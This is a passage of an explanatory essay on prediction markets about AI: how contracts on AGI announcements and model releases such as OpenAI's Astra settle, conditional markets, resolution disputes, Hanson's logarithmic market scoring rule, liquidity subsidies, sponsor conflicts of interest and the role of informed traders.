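Kalshi's version, as listed in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, pays out if OpenAI announces by a given date that it has attained AGI, with OpenAI itself as the source. The listed prices were 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Polymarket's version ends on 31 December 2026 and also accepts an announcement by "an official representative" of OpenAI. ClearMarket, a site that grades contracts by how clearly they settle, showed it at 12% in early June in *OpenAI announces it has achieved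 AGI before 2027?*. The site gave the contract a C because it relies on several sources and has no rule for choosing between them.

The Astra launch showed how this could cause trouble. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI was created, and that it was reasonable to think the industry was already in the AGI era. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI παρουσιάζει το Astra ως αφετηρία της εποχής AGI* (2026) adds that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described AGI as at best a poorly defined marketing term. Brockman is surely an official representative, but a guess about how people will later see Astra isn't quite an announcement, so No looks like the better answer. A more confident statement from him could have changed the answer to Yes without any change in the technology.

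These contracts are also open to gaming, since OpenAI can decide the outcome. An official who read the 44% as the chance of human-level AI before 2030 would be seriously mistaken. OpenAI might announce early for publicity, or another company might reach human-level AI first, in which case the contract could pay nothing.

A question can also define AGI with a score. The play-money market *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses a scale from Hendrycks and colleagues that gives equal weight to ten kinds of mental ability. The threshold is above 95%, while GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in the tenth would get only 90%, so a company couldn't reach the threshold by excelling at mathematics and coding alone. Somebody still has to run the tests and judge the results. Several contracts on narrower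 abilities would probably be more useful to most readers than any single AGI contract, because readers disagree about which abilities matter.

### When is a model released?

OpenAI released Astra in stages. On 3 September, it gave the model to a limited number of organisations and said that paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days. It had announced nothing for free users, according to Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*.

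The rules in Polymarket's *OpenAI's Astra released by…?* (2026) required OpenAI to make the model available to the general public. An open beta or an open waiting list counted, but a closed beta or "any form of private access" did not. Read literally, these rules mean the contract for 3 September should resolve No, because only selected organisations had access. A later Polymarket page describes the launch as a limited preview before a broader rollout. A contract for a later date would resolve Yes if ordinary subscribers could use the model by then. *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) reported that the 3 September contract was trading at 85.5% the day before the launch, so a trader who bought at that price could be right about the launch date and still lose money.

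Kalshi's general terms for model releases are looser in one respect, because they count a release to only some paying members. A release to a hand-picked company that pays for early access could fall under either that rule or the exclusion of closed betas.

The model's name mattered too. On 28 March 2025, more than 17 months before the launch, Kalshi certified a contract on the release of GPT-6 (CFTC, *Designated Contract Market Products*, 2025). By August 2026, OpenAI was calling its next model Astra and had not said whether it would also be GPT-6. Traders could choose among four sets of rules, the third from Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?*.

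| Contract | Models that count |
|---|---|
| Kalshi, GPT-6 | A model called GPT-6 or a higher number |
| Kalshi, Astra | Any variant of the name Astra, or the same underlying model under another name |
| Polymarket, GPT-6 | A model named GPT-6, or one recognised as GPT-5's successor |
| Polymarket, Astra | Any variant of the name Astra, or a model confirmed to be the same one |

OpenAI named the model "GPT-6 Astra", which satisfied all four naming rules. If OpenAI had called it just "Astra", Kalshi's GPT-6 contract would not have paid out, but Polymarket's might have.

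Before the launch, prices depended heavily on which name a contract used. On the morning of 2 September, Kalshi's contract on GPT-6 before October fell as low as 17 cents, while its contracts on Astra stayed at 93 cents or more. By 12:30 the GPT-6 price was about 84 cents, and Hari found no statement from OpenAI that explained the jump. Traders were nearly certain that OpenAI would release its next model that month and were betting on what it would be called, but someone who saw only the GPT-6 price at 11 a.m. would have concluded that a release was unlikely.

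### If this law passes, will that happen?

A conditional question is about what will happen if something else happens first. Prices on two ordinary contracts sometimes imply an answer. On the afternoon of 2 September, GPT-6 before October cost about 88 cents and Astra before October about 98.5 cents. Anything released as GPT-6 would almost certainly be Astra, so dividing the first price by the second gives the chance that Astra would carry the GPT-6 name if it came out in time:

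88 / 98.5 ≈ 89%

An exchange can also list a conditional contract directly and cancel the trades if the condition is not met. Policymakers might want a pair of contracts on whether a major AI-run cyberattack will happen next year, one that applies if Congress passes a licensing law for large AI models and one that applies if it doesn't. A higher price on the first contract would raise the question of whether the law makes attacks more likely.

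It may not, because whatever makes attacks likely may also persuade Congress to act. Imagine 100 equally likely scenarios. In 50 of them, AI turns out to be dangerous early in the year, and Congress passes the law in 40 of those. In the other 50, AI seems safe, and Congress passes the law in 10. Suppose the law always cuts the chance of an attack by ten percentage points.

| | Law passes | Law fails |
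|---|---|---|
| AI turns out dangerous | 20 attacks in 40 scenarios (50%) | 6 attacks in 10 scenarios (60%) |
| AI seems safe | 1 attack in 10 scenarios (10%) | 8 attacks in 40 scenarios (20%) |
| All scenarios | 21 attacks in 50 scenarios (42%) | 14 attacks in 50 scenarios (28%) |

Accurate prices would be 42 cents if the law passes and 28 cents if it fails, so the law appears to raise the risk by 14 points although it lowers the risk by 10. This happens because traders correctly treat the law's passage as evidence that AI has turned out to be dangerous.

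An insurer planning for the law to pass should use the 42% figure, but a senator deciding how to vote on the law should not compare the 42% with the 28%.

Alexander illustrates the same problem with oil discoveries and presidential elections, and suggests a partial solution in which people trade today on what the two conditional prices will be just before the decision. By then, traders should know whether AI is dangerous. If it is, the prices will be 50 cents with the law and 60 without it, and if it isn't, they will be 10 and 20. Each case has a probability of one half, so today's expected prices are 30 cents with the law and 40 without it, and the 10-cent difference is now the law's true effect.

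This works only if traders know everything that affects the vote. If senators see a secret briefing the night before, the problem returns. The scheme also needs active trading on both outcomes, even when everyone expects the law to fail and most trades to be cancelled. According to Schwarz, Metaculus has tried conditional questions but has not found institutions that use the answers. Schwarz also mentions serious technical barriers for forecasters.

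### Disputed results

Even careful wording leaves room for disputes. Kalshi's staff decide how its contracts settle. On Polymarket, when token holders vote on a challenged answer, the losing side forfeits tokens to the winners. Each voter therefore tries to vote with the majority, and the true answer is usually the easiest one for everyone to settle on. Alexander describes several cases in which traders objected to the result or the process failed:

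- Polymarket traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. He wore jackets that news outlets first declined to call suits and later did. Voters changed sides several times before they settled on No.
- Kalshi settled a contract on the Oscars audience with the first figure in the New York Times. The paper published a higher figure the next day, but Kalshi kept its ruling.
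- A Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture a Ukrainian town relied on a research institute's map. Hours before the deadline, the map falsely showed the town as captured, and Polymarket paid the Yes holders. The institute called the edit unapproved and dismissed a staff member.
- Holders of Yes contracts on a US–Ukraine mineral deal called for a vote when Polymarket's employees were away and few voters were paying attention. An employee recommended No with two minutes left, then switched to Yes when it was clear that Yes would win.

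Alexander considers only the mineral deal a real breakdown of the voting system. Polymarket settles about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi nearly five thousand, so he is not surprised that a few go wrong.

AI contracts can run into the same problems. The meaning of "AGI" could be disputed as the suit was, with much more money at stake, and an early benchmark score may change after a recount, as the Oscars figure did. LM Arena is in a similar position to the institute with the map, since millions of dollars depend on one organisation's web page. Kalshi's rules for the best-AI contract bar employees of the source from trading, which helps, though an employee could still tip off a friend.

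Rules also differ between sites, and between contracts on the same site. If two models have the same score in Kalshi's top-model contract, the one with more votes wins, and if they are still tied, the one released earlier wins. Polymarket's rules, as reproduced in Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, use the alphabetical order of company names as the final tie-break, so Google would beat xAI. Kalshi checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern time, while the Polymarket contract in Accrue's *Will Company F have the best AI model* used noon. If LM Arena closed permanently, Polymarket would settle its best-company contract with another source, but its contract on the highest score would resolve to No.

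Polymarket has also offered versions with style control on. One of them, in Struct's *Will any other model be the top AI model*, attracted 35 traders and $1,182. Each added version spreads the available traders across more markets.

Hall proposes that exchanges agree on shared definitions, as rival banks did for credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults. For AI, a good first step would be a common definition of a model release, since release contracts are popular and the Astra rules were already fairly similar.

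### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose that a college trains people for call centres and wants to know whether AI will replace customer service workers. Its question has no date, doesn't define "replace", and assumes that someone can tell which job losses AI caused. The college mainly needs to know how many jobs there will be, so it could sponsor this contract:

*Will US employment of customer service representatives in May 2027 be at least 10% lower than in May 2025?*

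- Source: the national estimates for occupation 43-4051 in the BLS series Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics.
- Payout: Yes contracts pay $1 if the May 2027 estimate is at least 10% below the May 2025 estimate. Otherwise, No contracts pay $1.
- Revisions: the exchange prints the May 2025 estimate and the exact threshold in the contract before trading opens. For May 2027, only the first published estimate counts.
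- Changes to the series: if BLS redefines the occupation or stops publishing the estimate, the contract settles at its average price in the week before the announcement.
- Delay: if BLS has not published the estimate by 31 December 2028, the contract settles at its average price over the previous week.

The rule on revisions prevents a repeat of the Oscars dispute. If BLS changes its methods, the market settles at an average price so that neither side gets a windfall, though traders might try to push the price during that week. The question no longer mentions AI, which makes the result checkable, but a recession could also produce a Yes.

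A second contract, on the national unemployment rate, would help readers interpret the first. If the chance of a 10% fall in customer service jobs doubled while expected unemployment stayed the same, a recession would be an unlikely explanation. Versions of the first contract with thresholds of 5% and 20% would show whether traders expected a mild decline or a collapse. The 5% version might be the most informative, because figures based on three years of survey responses could understate a rapid fall.

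BLS normally publishes its May estimates the following spring, so traders would have to wait until 2028 for their money. Call-centre companies have a financial interest in the answer and may trade anyway. If they don't, the college will need to pay a subsidy to attract other traders.

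## Paying for a market deep enough to trade in

The college's contract on customer service jobs would open with an almost empty order book. Suppose an economist could work out the chance of a 10% fall in employment, but the research would take time worth $5,000. She finds only 200 Yes contracts on offer at 50 cents each. If the true chance turned out to be 60%, she could expect to make $20 from them, so she doesn't do the research. Other experts make the same calculation and stay away too. Without trades, nobody has a reason to post larger offers, so the market stays too small to justify the research.

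Most markets on public policy are stuck like this. In *Building the truth machine*, Hall reports that the spread, the gap between bid and ask, typically exceeds 20% of the midpoint price in political markets. Across all subjects, *Finding the Edges of Prediction Markets* found a median spread of about 2% on Polymarket and 9% on Kalshi on 10 and 11 January 2026.

The same essay estimates a market maker's profit as trading volume times the spread, minus costs. The contract on the highest LM Arena score had $38 of trading in a day, which would have earned a market maker about $3.40 before costs at Kalshi's median spread. The essay's rough guess, based on data from cryptocurrency exchanges, is that a market needs about $50,000 of trading a day to support professional market makers. Few AI contracts come near that threshold, though its exact value is debatable.

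A sponsor can break the circle by paying for depth before the traders arrive.

### A formula that always quotes a price

The economist Robin Hanson invented a way to do this without any market makers. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed market scoring rules, which work even when only one person wants to trade. The best known is the logarithmic market scoring rule. A program sells Yes and No contracts to anyone who asks, and its prices depend only on how many of each it has sold. If it has sold y Yes contracts and n No contracts, its cost function is

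C(y, n) = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, e is about 2.718, and b is an amount of money that the sponsor chooses. A trader pays the difference between C after her purchase and C before it. The price of the next Yes contract is

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Before anyone has traded, y and n are both zero, so the price is 50 cents. Each Yes purchase raises it and each No purchase lowers it. A larger b makes the price move less for a given purchase. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, points out that the spread is zero for very small trades. Larger trades cost more per contract because each contract bought raises the price of the next.

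Suppose the sponsor sets b at $10,000, and a trader knows that the true chance is 60%. She buys until the price reaches 60 cents, which takes 4,054.65 contracts and costs $2,231.44, or about 55 cents each. Her expected profit is

0.60 × $4,054.65 − $2,231.44 ≈ $201

The sponsor's possible loss is limited, however many people trade. If traders keep buying Yes until the price is almost a dollar, and the event then happens, the sponsor owes y dollars and has collected C(y, 0) − C(0, 0). When y is very large, C(y, 0) is almost exactly y, so the loss is almost exactly C(0, 0), which is b ln 2. With b at $10,000, that is $6,931.

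The rule also pays traders for improving a forecast. The trader who moved the price from 50% to 60% gains b × ln(0.6/0.5), or $1,823, if the event happens and loses $2,231 if it doesn't. The next trader's gain or loss depends on how much he improves on 60%. If she is the only trader, the sponsor has in effect hired one forecaster and paid her for accuracy. Hanson shows that a crowd costs no more, because the total payment depends only on the first and last prices.

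A sponsor who already has an opinion can save money by starting the price there. A sponsor who believes the chance is 10% and starts the price at 10% expects to pay at most $3,251 instead of $6,931. But the worst possible loss rises to $23,026, which could occur if the event happens after the program has sold Yes contracts very cheaply.

The logarithmic rule has another advantage for policy questions. A sponsor might run one market on whether Congress will license large AI models and another on whether a major AI-run cyberattack will happen. Letting people bet on every combination of the two results would cost the sponsor no more than running the two markets separately. A bet on whether an attack will happen if the law passes also leaves the law's own probability unchanged. However, the prices can become very hard to compute when there are many questions, and traders may still treat the law's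 passage as a sign of danger.

### What it costs to make research pay

The economist needs an expected profit of $5,000, but with b at $10,000 she can expect only $201. Her expected profit is proportional to b, so b has to be about $248,000, which puts the sponsor's worst loss at about $172,000. She would also have to stake about $55,000, with a 40% chance of losing all of it. If that risk worries her, she will buy less, and the sponsor will need an even larger b.

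How much she can earn depends heavily on how wrong the price was. In the table, the starting price is 50% and the research costs $5,000.

| True chance | Expected profit if b = $10,000 | b needed for a $5,000 profit | Sponsor's worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $50 | $998,000 | $692,000 |
| 60% | $201 | $248,000 | $172,000 |
| 75% | $1,308 | $38,000 | $26,000 |
| 90% | $3,681 | $14,000 | $9,400 |

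A trader who corrects an error half as large earns about a quarter of the profit. A modest subsidy can therefore reward an engineer who knows that Model X has failed its safety tests, which might move the chance of release from 50% to 10%. It offers little to an economist whose month of work would move a forecast of job losses from 50% to 55%. Many hard questions about AI need work like the economist's, because the evidence is public but difficult to interpret. Competition reduces the incentive further, because if two economists do the same research, the first to trade moves the price and takes the profit.

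The sponsor's cost depends on when trading stops. Suppose it stops with the price at 60%, and 60% is correct. The sponsor will lose about $45,000 if the event happens and gain about $55,000 if it doesn't. That is an average loss of $5,000, which equals the economist's expected profit and is a fair price for $5,000 of research. But if trading continues until everyone knows the answer, the sponsor loses the whole $172,000 either way. The economist still expects only $5,000 of it, and the other $167,000 goes, on average, to people who trade quickly when the news comes out and have done no forecasting.

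A sponsor should therefore close the market before the answer becomes public. The college could end trading in its employment contract the night before BLS publishes its estimate, though monthly job figures will already have given traders some idea of it. Lab A can announce Model X on any morning, so nobody could reliably close that market in time.

For $172,000, the college could instead buy about 17 forecasts from human superforecasters at $10,000 each. The formula makes more sense when the college couldn't find and hire the people who have the knowledge.

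### Why Polymarket gave up automated market making

Polymarket first used a different formula, and outside investors supplied the money. They put equal numbers of Yes and No shares into a pool, and a program traded from the pool, keeping the number of Yes shares times the number of No shares constant.

Suppose investors put 10,000 Yes shares and 10,000 No shares into the pool. The pool is worth $10,000, because one share of every pair will pay a dollar. As traders buy Yes, the pool loses Yes shares and gains No shares. When the Yes price reaches 90 cents, the pool holds 3,333 Yes shares and 30,000 No shares. If trading stops there and the event happens, the investors get back $3,333. If the price reaches 99 cents first, they get back about $1,005. Trading fees offset some of the loss.

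According to *Finding the Edges of Prediction Markets*, investors consistently lost money this way, and in late 2022 Polymarket switched to an order book, where market makers set their own prices and earn the spread. In a master's thesis comparing the two systems, Parshant (2025) found that supplying liquidity was much more profitable on the order book than under the old system, where losses of this kind wiped out most of the potential profit. Investors protected themselves by adding money just in time for trades and removing it before the event resolved, so a market could lose its depth near the end.

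Hanson's formula loses money in much the same way, but its sponsor accepts the loss as the price of a forecast, while Polymarket's investors wanted a return. Their experience is a good reason not to fund a formula with money from people who expect a profit, but it is little evidence about whether a charity or a government should fund one. On today's exchanges, a sponsor could have a program post the formula's prices as ordinary bids and asks.

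### Paying people to post offers

Exchanges now mostly pay market makers to keep their markets deep enough to trade in. Kalshi's *Initial Market Maker Program*, which took effect in March 2024, required participants to quote prices in designated contracts during specified hours. Susquehanna, a large options trading firm, became Kalshi's first institutional market maker in April.

Kalshi also holds auctions in which firms state the lowest payment they would accept to meet quoting requirements in a group of contracts. In June 2026, Kalshi's *Liquidity Provider Program* listed groups on city temperatures, petrol prices, cryptocurrencies, music streaming and remarks by Donald Trump, but none on AI.

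Smaller traders can earn rewards too. Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program*, due to end on 1 January 2027, offers most US members a share of a daily reward of $1 to $1,000 in each market. Once a second, Kalshi records the order book and gives credit for large offers near the best price. A record counts only if the offers on each side add up to a target, which Kalshi sets between 100 and 20,000 contracts, so Kalshi pays out less when a market lacks depth. If the reward is $100, a trader earns a fifth of the credit, and the market meets its target 80% of the time, she receives $16.

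Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* describes a similar scheme that samples the order book once a minute. Offers close to the midpoint earn much more credit than those further away. If offers must be within 3 cents of the midpoint to qualify, one that is 1 cent away earns four times as much credit per contract as one that is 2 cents away. Traders who post offers on both sides earn more than those who post on only one. In some markets, Polymarket also gives market makers part of the fees that other traders pay.

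Polymarket used to choose which markets offered rewards to market makers. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Opens the Pipes* reports that anyone can now add rewards to any market, and that the company has suggested hedge funds and educational institutions as sponsors. TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work?* gives the example of a sponsor who deposits $1,000 with a daily limit of $100. Market makers share $100 a day for ten days, and the sponsor gets nothing back.

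Much of the reward money has gone to subjects that people already like to bet on. In April 2026, Struct's *Markets with Rewards* showed a tennis match in Monte Carlo with three sponsors and rewards of $2,404.50. Polymarket US set aside $250,000 for one week of American football, basketball and ice hockey contracts in December 2025, according to its *Incentive Programs*. In August 2026, Polymarket allocated up to $1 million to bets on cryptocurrency prices over periods of five minutes to four hours.

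### What $30 a day would buy

*Proposal*, an earlier LessWrong post, asked for $55,000 to support ten AI markets on Polymarket for six months, with rewards of $30 per market per day. At the time, a contract on whether AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad carried rewards of $5 a day and had few offers. The writer, an active Polymarket trader, argued that the most profitable traders ignore such markets because they can't bet enough in them to justify the research. The writer expected from experience that $30 a day would bring in significantly more offers, and that raising rewards further would help less.

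That comes to about $5,500 per market, which would also cover the worst possible loss from Hanson's formula with b at about $7,900. The formula pays people who move the price toward the truth, and it always quotes a price. The rewards pay people who post offers near the current price, whether or not that price is accurate, and the sponsor has to hope that the extra depth attracts better-informed traders. But market makers risk their own money, so $30 a day in rewards may buy far more depth than the formula could provide for the same cost.

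Market makers can also leave. The LessWrong post predicts that this will be a minor problem for AI markets, since the chance of something important happening within a year usually changes little from day to day. That seems right for markets on national employment but is wrong for some markets on release dates. Anyone who sold Yes contracts at 20 cents in Kalshi's GPT-6 market on the morning of 2 September would have been down about 64 cents on each by 12:30. After a loss like that, a market maker will ask for more than $30 a day or quote a wider spread.

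Slower traders may not benefit even if the quoted spread stays narrow on average. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2026) suggests that they may get the worst prices when news arrives, because faster traders take the good offers first. The paper illustrates this with simulated data, so it remains a hypothesis about real markets. A sponsor could test it by checking the prices traders paid as well as the quoted spread.

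Sponsors on regulated American exchanges will also have to consider filing requirements. Willkie's *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that in August 2026, CFTC staff told exchanges to describe the terms of their incentive programs fully when they file them, and recommended that they file any corrections to existing programs by 14 September.

### Who would fund markets on AI's effects?

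*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* describes AI companies and other firms exposed to AI as the most natural sponsors, because they have the money and the strongest reason to want the forecasts. A sponsor could post bids and asks itself, but it would then hold contracts that might lose value. The essay favors paying other people to post offers and take that risk. It expresses the hope that a market will keep going without support once enough people are trading.

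The essay acknowledges that it is unclear how much money this would take. Its suggestion that the subsidy could be temporary is also untested. A market on the Iran war might well survive the end of its rewards because people follow the war anyway, but interest in the number of bookkeepers employed in 2028 may disappear with the money. Trading by firms to insure against AI's effects on jobs might sustain such a market, but the essay says firms have so far shown too little demand for that insurance.

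Everyone can read the price for free, so each AI company would also prefer that another one paid. A joint fund would help. Hall would look first to the exchanges, which could spend some of their income from sports on policy markets, and then to foundations and IARPA, an American intelligence research agency that has funded forecasting tournaments. The exchanges may not be as rich as their trading volumes suggest. According to *Finding the Edges of Prediction Markets*, Polymarket was still losing money in January 2026, so any subsidy from it would have come from its investors.

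In *Well-capitalized prediction markets for measuring AI's economic impacts*, a proposal on Manifund, Andrey Fradkin of Boston University and Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute ask for $250,000 for four months of preparation. They would draft contracts on jobs, AI abilities and AI adoption, interview exchanges and market makers, and estimate the subsidy needed. None of the money would go into a market. They estimate that the full project would cost about $10 million. The proposal had raised nothing by 10 August 2026.

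The amounts are small for the industry but large for forecasting. The pilot would cost as much as that one week of sports rewards on Polymarket's US exchange, and about seven times the prize money in Metaculus's tournament on AI and jobs. $10 million would cover the worst losses on 58 questions like the economist's. Covering employment in all 830 or so BLS occupations at the one-, two- and five-year horizons the essay describes would take about 2,500 contracts. The project would have to cover only a few occupations or run much thinner markets.

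Manifund also lists ways the project could fail. Regulators might ban such contracts, too few people might trade even with a subsidy, or traders might forecast the economy no better than existing methods. The last would be the most expensive to discover, since it might become clear only after sponsors had subsidized several years of trading.

New contracts on AI's effects are appearing anyway. *AI Disruption Has Plenty of Opinions. Now It Has a Prediction Market* (Webster, 2026) announced that the business news site PYMNTS and the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com were opening a regulated market on how AI affects people and businesses. Listing questions is easier than attracting trades, and Kalshi's Covid markets, for example, were little traded.

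### Sponsors with a stake in the answer

A company that sells AI software would presumably like people to believe that AI will destroy few jobs. It couldn't easily buy that forecast by paying market makers, because the payments go to people who post offers on either side, and a deeper market makes it more expensive for anyone, including the company, to move the price.

The sponsor has much more influence over what people can bet on. It could pay for contracts on new medicines and none on layoffs. It could set the threshold at a 20% fall in employment when the real worry is a 5% fall, so that the published probability looks reassuring. It could also stop funding a market if the price became embarrassing.

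With Hanson's formula, the sponsor also chooses the starting price. If a company starts a contract on job losses at 5% and nobody trades, the public sees 5%. With b at $10,000, someone who knew that the true chance was 20% could expect to earn about $1,400 by correcting the price, so the company risks losing money on a misleading starting price if well-informed people are watching. But if finding the true chance takes $5,000 of research, traders may leave the price at 5%.

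Some sponsors will have bets of their own. According to TradeInformer, the most obvious reason to sponsor a market is that the sponsor has invested heavily in it and it has few traders. An investor holding 50,000 Yes contracts might pay for rewards so that she could sell her contracts without driving down the price. This would improve the market for everyone, but an official might take the new activity as a sign of public interest in the question.

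The conflict of interest is worst when the sponsor controls the outcome. If Lab A paid for a market on the release of Model X, it would be funding bets on its own decision. Contracts on employment levels are much safer because the sponsor has far less control over the result.

A reader's comment on *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* warned that a few big sponsors with similar views could create a market with a narrow spread and plenty of trading but no new information. This is a serious risk if the sponsors post the bids and asks themselves, because their opinions could then set the price. The risk is smaller if they only pay rewards, but a narrow spread would still show only that people are willing to trade, and those people may all be relying on the same public forecasts.

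Fradkin and Karger plan to write rules on conflicts of interest and arrange independent review of how contracts settle. They may also bar employees of leading AI companies from trading. The LessWrong writer, who stood to profit from larger rewards, offered to stay out of the sponsored markets or put in some of the money. Corporate sponsors could similarly promise not to trade, to let outside economists write the questions, and to pay for a contract's whole life in advance so that they couldn't withdraw the money if they disliked the price. The college would be a more neutral sponsor than a software company, but it probably can't risk $172,000 on one question.

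## Getting informed people to trade

A subsidy can fill an order book, but the price becomes more accurate only if people who know something trade. In *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Works in Progress, 2024), Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish sort traders into savers, gamblers and sharps. Sharps, or informed traders, trade because they know or have worked out something the price doesn't yet reflect. Hedgers, who trade to insure themselves, are a fourth group.

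- Savers want their money to grow, so they stay away. Someone who buys shares in a company gets part of what the company earns. Event contracts only move money from one trader to another, and fees make the total slightly smaller.
- Gamblers trade for excitement and will accept a small average loss.
- Hedgers accept a small average loss too, because the contract pays when something else goes wrong for them.
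- Informed traders come to make a profit, and in a prediction market their profit is somebody else's loss.

### Why informed traders need company

Suppose that everyone in the Model X market trades only for profit, started with the same beliefs, and knows that this is true of everyone else. The price is 45 cents, and an engineer offers to buy at 50. Anyone thinking of selling to her would conclude that she has good news about the release, and refuse. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general version of this in 1982. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) states that rational traders with the same starting beliefs generate no trade at all.

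Real traders are often confident that they know better than the person on the other side, so real markets seldom stop completely, but trading gets more expensive. A simple version of a 1985 model by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom shows how. A market maker thinks there is a 50% chance of release. Of every 100 customers, 10 know whether the release will happen, and the other 90 buy or sell at random. If it will happen, 55 customers buy (the 10 and half of the other 90). If it won't, 45 do. A purchase raises the market maker's estimate of the chance of release to 55%, so it has to charge 55 cents to break even.

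| Share of customers who know the answer | Bid | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50¢ | 50¢ |
| 10% | 45¢ | 55¢ |
| 50% | 25¢ | 75¢ |
| 90% | 5¢ | 95¢ |

If every customer knows the outcome, the market maker for a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens has to bid nothing and ask a dollar, and trade ends. Gamblers and hedgers make a market more informative even if they know nothing about the question, because the money they lose pays for other traders' research.

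Those losses can be large. *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?* (Gouker, 2026) reports a New York City Council finding that individual Kalshi users in the city lost $52.5 million between January and the start of November 2026, while institutional accounts there made significant gains. The average loss across about 484,000 individual accounts was $108. A sponsor who hopes that gamblers will pay for a forecast of job losses is hoping that more people will lose money in this way.

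### Why the money goes to sport

Gamblers like quick results. In late March 2024, according to Works in Progress, people had bet £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer, but £227,421 on a single match under way at the Napoli Cup, a minor tournament. Gamblers also like to bet on contests they follow, and few people follow statistics such as the number of bookkeepers in the United States.

Informed traders then go to the markets that attract gamblers. A trader earns $10 million by making 1% on a $1 billion market, but only $5 million by making 10% on a $50 million market. A good statistician would therefore earn more from finding tiny errors in football prices than large errors in AI prices.

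Whitaker and Mazlish concluded that prediction markets would stay small even without legal obstacles, at a time when only ten contracts on Kalshi had volume above $100,000. Hanania argues in *Prediction Markets Need Prestige* that the later boom disproved their main thesis but confirmed some of their larger points, and the trading figures support him. Radde (2026) reports in *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* that combined volume on Kalshi and Polymarket more than doubled in the two months to July 2026, mostly because of sport. In June and July together, sport accounted for more than $58 billion on Kalshi and nearly $22 billion on Polymarket.

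Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) and Mancino, Sevim and colleagues' *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) contain longer counts.

| Count | Period | Sport | Politics | Cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, Kalshi | July 2024 to April 2026 | 80% | 4% | 7% |
| Pew Research Center, Polymarket | July 2024 to April 2026 | 39% | 32% | 20% |
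| Mancino and colleagues, Polymarket | January 2024 to March 2026 | 39.5% | 29.0% | 23.9% |

The two sources measure volume differently. Pew counts every contract as $1, whatever it cost, so 1,000 contracts bought at 5 cents add $1,000 to the volume. Mancino and colleagues count the dollars that changed hands, so the same purchase adds $50. The Polymarket shares are about the same under both measures.

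Science and technology markets attract very little of the trading. In a 2025 count by the investment firm Paradigm, science, technology, engineering and mathematics together made up about 1.2% of a year's volume on the two platforms. DeFi Rate's *New Report* describes a report on 2025 in which technology and science volume grew more than seventeenfold, to $123 million a month, again with contracts counted at their full payout value.

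In Asterisk, Schwarz counted $25 million in trading on which company will have the top AI model, from January 2024 to 8 March 2026. That count leaves out markets on release dates and share sales. It is about 0.05% of the $52.8 billion that Mancino and colleagues report for all trading on Kalshi and Polymarket over nearly the same period. Schwarz's figure is probably well out of date, since a single Kalshi contract on the best AI had drawn $8.72 million by August.

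Trading volume exaggerates sport's lead, because sports bettors trade often and their bets settle quickly. The report that DeFi Rate describes found that politics, elections and economics together had 2.5 times as much open interest on Kalshi as sport.

Gamblers will also wait for a result if they care enough about the contest. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports that people traded $2.7 billion on the midterms, less than the roughly $3 billion they had already traded on the 2028 elections. The best-AI contract may also attract gamblers who are willing to wait, since its followers already have favorites. A contract on customer service jobs doesn't have that appeal, so it needs another source of traders.

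### How many traders are enough?

Prediction markets need fewer traders than one might think to forecast accurately. The University of Iowa's 1988 election market had about 200 traders, none of whom could stake more than $500. It forecast that Michael Dukakis would get 45.2% of the vote, and he got 45.4%, according to the television station KEYT. Wolfers and Zitzewitz documented accurate forecasts from markets with only 20 to 60 participants.

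Siemroth argues on theoretical grounds that traders with more money have more to gain from research and can buy more contracts, so the best-informed traders tend to move the price most. A few such traders may be enough to make the price informative.

Data from Polymarket support this. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram summarizes a study he and three colleagues did of 1.7 million accounts from 2023 to 2025. About 3% of the accounts consistently made profits, and their trades accounted for most of the movement of prices toward the truth. The other traders produced most of the volume, and their losses funded the informed minority's profits.

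The study separates skill from luck by comparing the direction of an account's trades with random directions, since a big win may be a fluke. Only 12% of the most profitable accounts showed skill, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the ‘Wisdom of Crowds’ on Polymarket*. The 3% figure could still be too high or too low. LeCompte (2026), in *Wisdom of a Few?*, reports that only 44% of the traders classed as skilled remained so in data not used to pick them, so some of them were probably lucky. The test also misses people who make one well-informed bet. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) points out that it classed as lucky three accounts that made $626,000 on the capture of Venezuela's president. An engineer who traded once on a failed safety test would look lucky as well.

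Three percent of 1.7 million is still more than 50,000 accounts, so the finding doesn't conflict with the success of small markets. The difficulty is getting any of those people into a particular market. One Polymarket contract on the top AI model attracted 35 traders. If they were a random sample of accounts, the chance that none of them was skilled would be

0.969³⁵ ≈ 33%

Skilled traders don't pick markets at random. They probably avoid small ones, which would make a small market more likely to have no skilled traders than random choice would suggest, although a specialist in AI might seek out a small market on AI. The 20 to 60 people in a successful small market may have been far better informed than 35 random Polymarket users.

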